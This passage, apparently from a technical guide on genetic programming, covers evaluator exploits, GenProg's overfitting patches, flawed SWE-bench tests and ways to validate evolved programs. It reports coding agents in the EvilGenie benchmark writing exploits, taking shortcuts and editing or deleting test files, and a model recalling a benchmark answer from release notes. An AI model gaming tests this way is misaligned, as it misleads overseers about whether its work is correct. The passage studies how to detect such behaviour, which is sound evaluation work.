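Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The checker flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs (16.6% with the database) and none of the weaker model's. The weaker model wrote fewer programs (101), but a 7.8% rate would have produced about eight exploits, so the difference is probably real for this task. Two models and one task are too few to establish a general rule. The weaker model also served as the checker in every run, and the paper doesn't report how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged. *EvilGenie*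 (2025), a benchmark for exploits by coding agents, combines language-model judges with held-out tests, detection of edited test files and human review. It finds that the automated methods suit different purposes.

The exploits on circle packing are notable because the audit of five evaluators used the same problem as a control, where its evaluator checked the circles themselves. Vesper's agents can edit files freely in their workspaces, and each starts from a copy of the project that includes the evaluation code. The weakness therefore seems to have been in Vesper's evaluator, not in the problem.

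According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve was designed mainly to construct mathematical objects with good numerical properties. Circle packing is a typical example. An evaluator can usually check such an object without trusting the program that built it, but the check has to be very precise. If it let circles overlap by 0.000015, a program could add half that amount to every radius and raise the total by about 0.0002, which is roughly the margin by which Vesper beat AlphaEvolve.

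### Whether each repair opens another gap

Some repairs worked the first time. Randomising the order of food and poison was enough, and once Karl Sims had corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed its physics. But Krcah's new measure for jumping and the physicists' new carbon model each led to another exploit. A repair removes one easy way to score well, and the search then favours the next easiest, which may not be the intended one.

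In these few cases, the repairs that lasted tended to measure the goal more directly. Ofria's final method compared programs with their ancestors instead of relying on a separate test, whereas Krcah replaced one indirect measure of jumping with another. If this pattern holds, pricing a Cloudcast plan from the real network should last. Requiring one copy of every expert may not, because it rules out only the most extreme neglect, which is giving an expert no copies at all.

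Repairs can also rule out good solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk. A single search kept the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They had thought it impossible to walk without any foot touching the ground, but one simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. A rule that the robot must stay upright would have seemed harmless but would have excluded this gait. The restriction to small edits similarly excludes the best program when that program has a completely different structure.

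Cheng and colleagues recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, because they may contain useful code. When a program uses an exploit, however, the evaluator has to replace its score instead of subtracting from it, because a program that scored ten billion would still be in first place after losing a million points.

A user can find some gaps before the run by scoring a few deliberately useless programs, such as ones that return nothing, always return the same value, copy the input, sleep, or try to delete the evaluator's files. If any of them scores well, the specification needs work. This test would have exposed all three flaws in the GenProg projects, but not the thick lens or the misplaced carbon atoms. Lehman and colleagues advise looking at simulated solutions regularly during a project, as Krcah did when his scores improved tenfold. Doing this after a short trial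 run lets the user add a missing requirement before the main search.

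## Program repair, where a test suite is the fitness function

In automated program repair, a system searches for a change that fixes a faulty program. The results give some idea of how often evolution satisfies a specification without meeting its goal, which anecdotes about exploits can't show. The fitness cases are tests that programmers wrote for their own use, and someone who knows the software can usually tell whether a proposed fix is right. The best-measured example is GenProg, the GP system whose sorting program returned an empty list. Its developers published the changes it proposed, called patches, along with the tests and scripts, and other researchers later checked the patches.

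### How GenProg works

GenProg starts with a C program that mostly works. The user supplies tests the program already passes, which describe the behaviour to keep, and at least one test it fails, which demonstrates the bug (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, 2009). The search ends when a candidate passes every test.

Each candidate is a modified copy of the original program. GenProg deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. It never writes new statements, because Weimer and colleagues assume that a program missing a check in one place probably has a similar check somewhere else. It also concentrates its edits on statements that run during the failing test but not during the passing ones.

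If K is the number of tests for existing behaviour that a candidate passes, and F is the number of originally failing tests that it passes, its fitness is

K + 10F.

A higher fitness score is better, and a candidate that doesn't compile scores 0. About a third of candidates (32%) didn't compile. The runs were short, with 40 candidates and at most ten generations.

When a candidate passes every test, GenProg removes the changes that the candidate doesn't need to pass. This makes the patch shorter and easier to read, but it would also remove a useful change that no test exercises.

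### Repairing a greatest-common-divisor program

Weimer and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that should print the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b:

1. If a is 0, print b.
2. While b is not 0, replace a with a − b if a is larger, and otherwise replace b with b − a.
3. Print a and exit.

If a is 0 and b is 55, step 1 prints the right answer, but the program then goes on to step 2 and subtracts 0 from 55 forever. This is the failing test. For 1,071 and 1,029 the program correctly prints 21, which is the behaviour to keep. With one test of each kind, three versions of the program score as follows:

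| Program | Result for 1,071 and 1,029 | Result for 0 and 55 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 55, but never stops | 1 |
| Print b and exit | 1,029 | 55 | 10 |
| Original with an exit after the first print | 21 | 55 | 11 |

The second program is correct only when b divides a, but its score is ten times the original's. If the user had supplied only the failing test, this program would have counted as a repair.

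The first print statement runs in the failing test but not in the passing one, so GenProg tends to make changes there. In the published example, it inserted two statements after the print, an exit and a copy of "a = a − b". The copy can never run because it follows the exit, so the clean-up step removed it. The repaired program is correct for every pair of non-negative whole numbers.

A program that printed 55 in one case and 21 in the other would pass both tests. GenProg can't build that program, because the original contains no statement that prints 21. The limits on its edits therefore help specify the repaired program, and they also make the search feasible. GenProg repaired the program in 54 of 100 trials, but in none when it didn't use the passing tests to decide where to edit.

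### Losing whatever the tests don't cover

Weimer and colleagues reported repairs for all ten programs they tried, but also that some of the repairs removed functionality. A source code formatter had gone into an endless loop on certain comments, and the patch removed its handling of one kind of comment. A Tetris game no longer read its users' preference files after its repair.

Weimer and colleagues' experiment with nullhttpd, a small web server, shows the effect of a single test. An attacker could take over the server by sending a POST request, the kind a browser uses to send data, with a negative length. The user's tests included an ordinary POST request, and GenProg's repair passed such requests to another part of the server that checked the length. When the researchers left out that test, the repair made the server reject every POST request.

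### The claim of 55 repairs

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried GenProg on a much larger scale in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012). They searched the histories of eight open-source programs for versions that passed tests earlier versions had failed. They found 105 defects in 5.1 million lines of code, with 10,193 tests. Of these defects, 44 were in PHP and 24 were in libtiff, a library for image files.

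To handle programs of this size, GenProg stored each candidate as a list of edits instead of a complete program. It scored each candidate on all the failing tests and a random tenth of the tests for existing behaviour, and ran the full test suite only on candidates that passed this sample.

The researchers reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects. Renting the computers cost $403, or $7.32 per repair including the failed searches (the paper's subtitle rounds this up to $8). They compared two of the 318 distinct patches with the developers' fixes and found them functionally equivalent, but they had not inspected all the patches by hand. To fix a fault in how Python handled dates, for example, GenProg removed the same 17 lines of code as the developers, who had also removed some leftovers.

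*GenProg*, a companion article by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, defines a repair as a change that makes the program pass a set of tests. A high score is therefore a repair by definition, so the count of 55 repairs could only be as reliable as the tests and the scripts that ran them.

### What the patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the published patches. They call a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if the patch removes the defect. They also examined two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

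| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg reportedly repaired, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Of its 414 patches, 110 were plausible and five were correct. Those five correctly repaired only two defects, so the $403 comes to about $200 per repaired defect. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did, but two correct repairs would still be very few for the remaining 69.

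Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only deleted a statement or block, or inserted a command that made the program leave a function or stop early, although the code in some of them looked complicated.

Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, the fourth system in the table, which can only remove functionality. It makes a condition always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement, and it tries these edits in a fixed order without evolution. It never had more than 1,700 candidates to consider for a defect, yet it found at least as many plausible and correct patches as GenProg. Kali is a trivial baseline that a more elaborate repair method ought to beat, as a constant is for symbolic regression.

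Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for repairing software either, but they suggest using its patches as clues to where a bug is. Their results support this. For 13 of the 24 defects where Kali's patch was plausible but wrong, the patch changed a line that the developers' fix also changed.

Two of the four researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had developed competing repair systems, but the team published a test case exposing each incorrect patch, so readers don't have to rely on the team's judgement. The team also cited a separate study that ran GenProg, Kali and a third system on Java programs, in which only eight of 42 plausible patches were undoubtedly correct.

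### Why so few were correct

The implausible patches passed because the tests' checks were weak. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes, normally 0 if nothing went wrong. They didn't compare the output image with the correct one, so GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that produced wrong output.

The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore break the script that was supposed to detect it, so a candidate could affect its own evaluator, as the evolved program that deleted its target files did. GenProg also read only the part of the exit status that is 0 after certain crashes, so it counted those crashes as successes.

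Thin test suites explain most of the patches that were plausible but wrong. Often the failing test was the only one that used a particular feature, so a patch that removed the feature passed every test. In libtiff, an incorrectly coded overflow check rejected a valid input. No test relied on the check to reject a bad input, so the patches removed it. This brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files. Human developers can work with the same thin tests because they already know that a compression program has to decompress files.

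To find out whether better tests would lead to correct patches, Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced them. The new runs produced 13 patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After the researchers added a test for each of these two defects, GenProg produced no patches. The procedure resembles counterexample-driven GP, except that people supplied the counterexamples instead of a solver. No patch is better than a harmful one, but the result also means that weak tests were not the only obstacle.

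GenProg was also limited by the range of edits it could make. SPR, one of Long and Rinard's systems, can make edits that GenProg can't. It can generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and for 12 of those the first patch that passed the tests was correct. GenProg can generate only three of the 20 correct patches. It had already repaired two defects correctly, so on this evidence even a perfect search would have added very few correct repairs. Copying existing statements worked for the greatest-common-divisor program because it already contained an exit command, but a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers found that only 3% to 17% could be built entirely from existing lines.

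The fitness function also gave the search almost no guidance. Most of the defects had a single failing test. Suppose a program passes 100 other tests. With the weights used in 2009, the original scores 100 and a complete repair scores 110. If the repair needs two edits, a candidate with only one of them still fails the test, so it scores at most 100. Selection can remove candidates that break something, but it can't favour a candidate that is halfway to a repair over the original. Qi and colleagues point out that evolution can easily turn into random search under these conditions. RSRepair, which uses random search, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg and with fewer trials.

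Comparing actual outputs would have ruled out most of the 304 implausible patches without changing the search. More tests would have ruled out the deletions, but neither change would have helped GenProg write missing logic.

### The GenProg developers look back

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that tests describe only part of what a program should do, but defend using them because most software has some tests and very little has a formal specification. Tests remain the standard way to guide automated repair, including repair with language models.

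Le Goues and colleagues also argue that standards of correctness have changed since 2012. Researchers now usually compare a patch with the developers' own fix, a standard they consider probably too strict because a bug can have many good fixes. Their example is a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server that attackers could crash with a malformed request. GenProg removed a faulty loop that handled very large request tags. With this patch the server can handle only 127 different tags, while the official fix allows more, but OpenLDAP defines only about 30, so the two patches behave identically in practice.

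Le Goues and colleagues also argue that deleting a feature can be acceptable. GenProg closed a security hole in PHP by disabling the feature that replaces single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests on a web server, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If an attack is under way and nobody is available to write a proper fix, losing a rarely used feature may be worth it.

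The argument is convincing in both examples, but it depends on knowing how many tags OpenLDAP defines or which requests the server receives, and GenProg's fitness function used neither fact. The same argument can't justify a patch that reopens a security hole. The retrospective is mainly about the *GenProg* article, which covered one fault in each of 16 programs, and it doesn't discuss the faulty scripts in the study of 105 defects.

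The harm a wrong patch does also depends on who receives it. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved programmers' chances of fixing a bug, while incorrect suggestions that passed the tests reduced those chances by a smaller amount. A programmer who reviews every patch can therefore tolerate some bad ones, but a system that installs patches automatically needs much stronger tests.

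### Later measurements and better scores

Researchers now call a patch overfitting if it passes the available tests but is wrong. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a measurement that 73% to 81% of patches for two collections of C programs were overfitting. It also gives a range of 92% to 98% for the three systems that Qi and colleagues studied, but those figures match the share of *defects* without a correct patch. Of the plausible patches from those systems, 89% to 95% were wrong.

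Overfitting has remained a problem since GenProg. *ComPass* (2026) describes it as a significant challenge, partly because developers have to inspect the patches by hand. The paper is part of a line of research on automatically predicting which plausible patches are correct. It defines a correct patch as one equivalent to the developers' intended fix, the standard that Le Goues and colleagues think is too strict.

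Other researchers have tried to give the search more information than the tests contain. Prophet, another system by Long and Rinard, learns from past human fixes which kinds of patch tend to be correct and tries those first. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (2020) describes a method by Mechtaev and colleagues that uses a second program known to behave correctly. This reference program can supply the right output for any new input, so the user isn't limited to the existing tests. However, most faulty programs don't have a reference program.

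Improving the fitness function has proved harder. *GenProg* describes its weights of 1 and 10 as an informed guess, and notes that related work chose more precise weights by measuring how closely fitness tracks a candidate's distance from a solution. Better weights can help decide how many working tests a candidate may break in exchange for passing the failing one, but they can't give partial credit on a single pass-or-fail test. Partial credit would require a finer measure, such as how far the output is from the correct one, with the same drawbacks that edit distance has on other programming problems.

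Improvements to the search are also hard to evaluate when the tests stay the same. In *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair*, Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest (2012) changed how GenProg combined and selected its edits, which raised the number of repairs from 55 to 60. As in the earlier study, they counted any patch that passed the tests as a repair, so the five extra repairs may all be incorrect.

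### Tests that reject correct programs

A test suite can also be too demanding. The clearest figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that AI developers use to measure how well language models fix software. For each problem, the model receives a description of an issue in a Python project. Hidden tests check whether the issue is gone and whether everything else still works. GenProg uses the same two kinds of tests. The SWE-bench tests grade finished answers and don't guide an evolutionary search, but the same faults would matter in a fitness function.

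In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
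| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | A test for the tool Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests for a function in the library SymPy cover three issues, and the description covers one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% applies only to that subset. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated for the full set. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

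If nobody could solve those 82 problems from their descriptions alone, a model that hadn't seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement. But models could also gain points by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the project's release notes. A test that is too narrow can therefore fail a correct solution and pass one from a model that has seen the original fix.

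Adding tests makes it harder for a patch that deletes a feature to pass, but it can also cause the suite to reject a correct program, because each new test may contain a requirement that the user never intended. If every test had a 1% chance of rejecting a particular correct program, independently of the others, the program would pass all 100 tests in a suite only 37% of the time. A simple check is to run the tests on two or three correct solutions that different people wrote. If a solution fails a test, that test probably depends on a detail such as a function's name.

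Careful review reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. Three software experts examined every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release to remove unfair tests. After auditing the benchmark, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

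## Deciding whether to accept the evolved program

A GP run returns a program and its score, but the score is a poor basis for deciding whether to use the program, because the search selected it for scoring well. Even when no program exploits a flaw in the specification, the selected program's score usually overstates its quality.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and higher scores are better. The error might come from the particular fitness cases in the user's sample. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2.

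The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error.

| Candidates scored | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
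| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

More search still finds better programs here, but the gap between the best candidate's score and its quality grows from 1.09 with ten candidates to 2.29 with 1,000. The errors will be different on new cases, so the best of 1,000 should score only about 2.29 on them, half its original score, even though nothing has gone wrong.

Quality's share is one half only when the errors are as large as the differences in quality. With four times as many independent cases, the error's standard deviation halves and quality's share rises to 80%. The highest-scoring of 1,000 programs then has an average score of 3.62 and an average true quality of 2.90. This kind of error disappears if the cases cover every possible input.

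GP also breaks the assumption that candidates are independent. Children resemble their parents, so 25,000 related programs have fewer separate chances of a lucky score than 25,000 unrelated ones. But a child can inherit its parent's lucky fit to the cases and improve on it, which a program drawn at random can't do.

The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that a flaw in the evaluator adds 10 points to the scores of ten of the 1,000 candidates. The winner is then almost certainly the best of those ten, with an average score of 12.18 and an average true quality of 1.09. Without the flaw, the winner's true quality would have averaged 2.29. Errors with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, can be even worse. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, the true quality of the best of 1,000 averages less than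 0.01. The search then picks the candidate with the largest error almost regardless of its quality, and beyond some point more searching makes the result worse.

The calculation fails when the search can build errors rather than find them by chance. Selection spreads and refines an exploit like any other useful code, and a language model can write code that targets a flaw in the evaluator. This is a severe case of Goodhart's law, and the size of the gap between measured and true fitness depends on how easily programs can reach the flaw. Fresh cases may not expose the exploit, because it can work on any case the same evaluator scores.

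### Fresh cases from the same source

The first check is to run the program on cases the user held out of evolution. In program synthesis, passing these cases is part of the usual definition of success. The first Program Synthesis Benchmark suite, PSB1, has 29 problems from introductory programming courses. Helmuth (2015), who compiled it with Lee Spector, counts a run as successful only if its program makes no errors on either the fitness cases or a separate test set. According to *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (2023), PSB1's fitness cases are edge cases, with random ones added if there are too few, and its test cases are all random.

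In *PSB2*, Helmuth and Kelly (2021) introduced a harder suite of 25 problems, each with a small set of edge cases and a million random examples. For each problem, *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) used 200 or 50 fitness cases, starting with the edge cases, and used 2,000 random cases for testing. Each GP run drew new sets, as Helmuth and Kelly recommend, so one unusual sample couldn't affect every run.

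In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) examined 899 programs that had passed every fitness case on 24 of the PSB1 problems. Of these, 313 (35%) failed at least one unseen case. The failure rate depended heavily on the problem. All eight programs for Count Odds passed the unseen cases, while all 14 for Super Anagrams failed.

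A program that passes every held-out case may still be wrong. If it passes N independent random cases, the user can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than about 3/N of inputs. For 2,000 cases, that is 0.15%. For ten cases, the exact figure is 26%, which is too high for most purposes. Random cases are also unlikely to include rare inputs. If the user misunderstood the task when writing the desired outputs, the held-out cases contain the same mistake as the fitness cases.

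### Whether GP can do without held-out cases

Setting cases aside leaves fewer for evolution to use. A user might hope to avoid this by preventing overfitting. Poli and colleagues describe several ways to do so, such as changing the fitness cases during the run, controlling program size, and adding a measure of complexity from information theory to the fitness function.

These methods can reduce overfitting, but they can't show the user how much remains. PushGP, which evolved the 899 programs, doesn't have the usual tendency for programs to keep growing, yet 35% of its apparent solutions still failed. Poli and colleagues warn against using all the available data for training, because this leaves no unseen data for checking the program.

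When cases are scarce, the user can use cross-validation. For example, the user might split 50 cases into five groups of ten and run GP five times, each time leaving out a different group and testing the result on it. Every case is then used for both training and testing. The five results estimate how well this way of running GP works, but each run may produce a different program. If the user then evolves a final program on all 50 cases, that program will not have been tested on new cases.

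Held-out cases are unnecessary when the fitness cases include every possible input, when the user can prove the program correct, or when the goal is a single construction such as a cap set.

### Inputs unlike the fitness cases

Fresh cases from the same source can't show how the program behaves outside the range they cover. If the customer will use it on inputs outside that range, it is better to discover a failure beforehand. The user may not know the right answers for those inputs, but can still look for crashes, infinite values and implausibly large outputs. Poli and colleagues advise GP users not to let customers test a program on data unrelated to the training data, since GP has no information about data it wasn't given. That advice is fair if the test is meant to judge GP rather than to check whether the program is fit for the customer's use.

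In *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Liu and Gonski (2026) tested evolved programs on data from a different source. The programs searched particle-collision data for new particles, which appear as narrow peaks on a smooth background. Each dataset had zero, one or two peaks, and the program had to report how many there were and where. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, wrote and revised the programs in a population of 32 over 20 generations.

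The fitness function used synthetic datasets made from the development data. Yue and colleagues also had 12 hidden datasets, four of each kind, which came from a different simulation and were not used in selection. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Programs | Synthetic data | Hidden data, overall | No peak | One peak | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 0.49 | 0.382 | 0.805 | 0.163 | 0.177 |
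| Generation 12 | 0.99 | 0.626 | 0.898 | 0.584 | 0.397 |
| Generation 20 | 0.99 | 0.509 | 0.477 | 0.640 | 0.411 |
| Program with the best synthetic score | – | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.642 | 0.289 |
| Program written by the researchers | – | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.599 | 0.468 |

After generation 15, fitness on the synthetic data kept rising while performance on the hidden datasets without a peak got worse. A program scores 1 on such a dataset if it reports nothing and 0 otherwise. With 32 programs and four datasets, the fall from 0.898 to 0.477 means false discoveries rose from 13 to 67 out of 128. The scores for one and two peaks improved slightly over the same period, so the overall average understates this decline. It is therefore worth breaking down held-out results by kind of case.

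The program with the best synthetic score didn't have this fault. It had been stable since generation 14 and never reported a peak that wasn't there. Its overall score was lower than the researchers' own program's, but with only 12 datasets its 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.76, so the comparison is inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a population can overfit while its fitness looks excellent, but weaker evidence about the program a user would have accepted.

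A smaller model failed more clearly. Its programs improved from 0.33 to 0.55 on the synthetic data, but the selected ones scored 0.333 on the hidden data, the same as a program that always reports no peak. They depended on the width of the synthetic peaks, and the hidden peaks were wider. Scoring a trivial program on the same hidden data takes almost no effort and makes a result like this easy to recognise.

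### Why held-out cases wear out

The average hidden score was higher at generation 12 than at generation 20. Going back to a program from generation 12 for that reason would mean using the hidden data to help choose the program, so its hidden score would be biased upwards, like any other score used to pick a winner.

Yue and colleagues give an example of the size of this effect. After they trained the larger model further, it wrote 32 programs, each in a single attempt. These programs averaged 0.457 on the hidden datasets, and the best scored 0.683. They call 0.683 an optimistic upper bound, since nobody could have identified that program without looking at the hidden scores.

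The same thing happens with pass-or-fail cases. Suppose a user has 200 held-out cases and 20 programs from different runs, each wrong on 1% of inputs. Each program has a 13% chance of passing all 200 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 94% chance that at least one will pass, so a user who keeps trying programs until one passes will probably accept a wrong program.

Poli and colleagues say that performance on the validation data should never decide which answer to present to a customer. A user who needs to compare several programs can split the held-out cases in two, use one part to choose a program, and test only that program on the other. If the program fails that test, it is sensible to add the failed case to the fitness cases, but the next program will need new held-out cases. Generating new cases is easy when a trusted program can supply the answers, but expensive when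 each one requires an experiment.

### Properties that must always hold

The user can check some properties of a program without knowing the right output for each input. A sorting program must return the same values it received, and a program that finds the larger of two numbers must give the same answer when the numbers are swapped. A computer can test these properties on millions of random inputs, including kinds of input that the fitness cases left out.

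This check can find a wrong answer, but a program can satisfy a property and still be wrong. For example, a correct leap-year program must give the same answer for years that are 400 years apart. The incorrect rule "divisible by 4" satisfies this property, and so does a program that always answers "not a leap year". A stronger property is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. Both programs fail this test, because the first gives 100 leap years and the second gives 0. A program that labels the wrong 97 years as leap years and repeats the pattern every 400 years would still pass.

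Properties are most useful for deciding whether to accept a program if they weren't part of the fitness function. Once evolution has selected for a property, its presence is weaker evidence that the program has learned the task. The user still has to confirm that the property holds, especially if breaking it would be dangerous.

### Simplifying the program

Evolved programs often contain code that has no effect on the output for the fitness cases but can change it for other inputs. Removing this code makes a program easier to read and can also correct errors on those other inputs.

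Helmuth and colleagues tested simplification on their 899 programs. At each step, the software removed or disabled a few randomly chosen pieces and reran the program on the fitness cases. It kept the change if every error stayed the same and otherwise undid it. After 10,000 steps, most programs were half their original size or less. Simplifying one program took as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000. Because the result depends on which pieces the software tries first, they simplified each program 100 times with each of five methods, for about 450,000 simplifications.

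| Program before simplification | Simplified versions that passed the unseen cases | Simplified versions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the unseen cases | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Failed at least one | 53,787 | 102,617 |

Simplifying a failing program fixed it about a third of the time, while simplifying a good program broke it 1.3% of the time. Overall, simplification lowered the failure rate from 35% to 24%. The five simplification methods performed about equally well, so Helmuth and colleagues recommend that PushGP users always apply one of them.

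Most of the repaired programs were very short after simplification. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that large programs often contain separate pieces that fit individual cases without capturing the rule behind them. Simplification can't remove those pieces if the program needs them to pass the fitness cases. The benefit of simplification may also be specific to Push, a language in which a program still runs after losing almost any piece. Helmuth and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment on symbolic regression and classification before assuming that simplification works there.

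Like GenProg's clean-up step, simplification can remove code that matters only for untested inputs. One program for the Double Letters problem passed the unseen cases, but only 37 of the 100 simplified versions that one method produced from it did. The user should therefore test the simplified program again. It is better to simplify before the first held-out test, so that the result applies to the program the user will run. If simplified versions of the same program give different outputs for an input, that input is a good one to ask an expert about.

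Algebraic simplification, such as replacing x + 0 with x, is safer because it preserves the output on every input, which also means it can't repair a wrong program. Poli and colleagues still recommend checking that a tidied program works, since tidying may introduce mistakes, such as rounding a constant too far.

### Reading the code

Some faults are easier to see in the code than in the outputs. A reader can look for a special case that matches a single input, a list of stored answers, an input the program ignores, or a command that accesses the evaluator's files. Poli and colleagues count the visible program as an advantage of GP over some other methods, and suggest drawing the whole program as a figure. But evolved code is often hard to follow, and a reader can easily miss a small numerical mistake or reject a correct solution because it looks strange.

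*EvilGenie* compares reading the code with two other checks. Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) each attempted 154 hard programming problems. They could see most of the tests and edit the test files, but up to ten tests per problem stayed hidden. These agents aren't GP systems, but a user could apply the same checks to programs that a language model writes during evolution.

The hidden tests flagged 14 submissions that had passed every visible test. Seven were exploits, and three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an edge case. *EvilGenie* counts these four as false alarms because it measures cheating, but a user deciding whether to accept a program would be right to reject them. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts on one problem because the tests for it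 covered too few kinds of input.

Detecting edits to the test files was less informative. On problems with fair tests, it flagged six submissions in which Gemini had deleted or changed the test script. All six programs were correct, and most of the deletions seemed to be harmless tidying. An edit is a good reason to run the program again with clean files, but it doesn't show that the program is wrong. This check would also miss answers stored in the program itself.

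Language models that read the code did best at recognising exploits. On problems with fair tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known exploit, and two other models made no errors. On problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contained mistakes, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two programs and missed two exploits. The evidence is thin, because only 12 of the 308 submissions used to compare the judges were exploits. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked some of the others, so an exploit that every check missed could have gone uncounted. *EvilGenie* also cites work in which language-model judges did substantially worse on larger pieces of software.

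Reading the code and running hidden tests work well together when deciding whether to accept an evolved program. A judge reading the code can recognise a shortcut that happens to pass every test. Hidden tests can reject a program that takes no shortcut but is too slow, which a judge looking only for cheating would have no reason to flag.

### Proving the program correct

If the user has a formal specification, a solver may be able to check whether the program meets it on every permitted input. Counterexample-driven GP does this during evolution, but the user can also do it once at the end. A proof has no sampling error, so its reliability doesn't depend on how many candidates the search tried.

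A proof shows only that the program meets the specification. The earlier specification for the larger of two integers, x and y, requires the output to equal one of them. Without that rule, a solver could prove x² + y² correct for all integers, although it returns 25 for 3 and 4. A proof could also miss an overflow like the one in the averaging task if the solver's arithmetic differs from the computer's. Running a proven program on a few ordinary inputs and a few extreme ones takes little time and would expose both mistakes.
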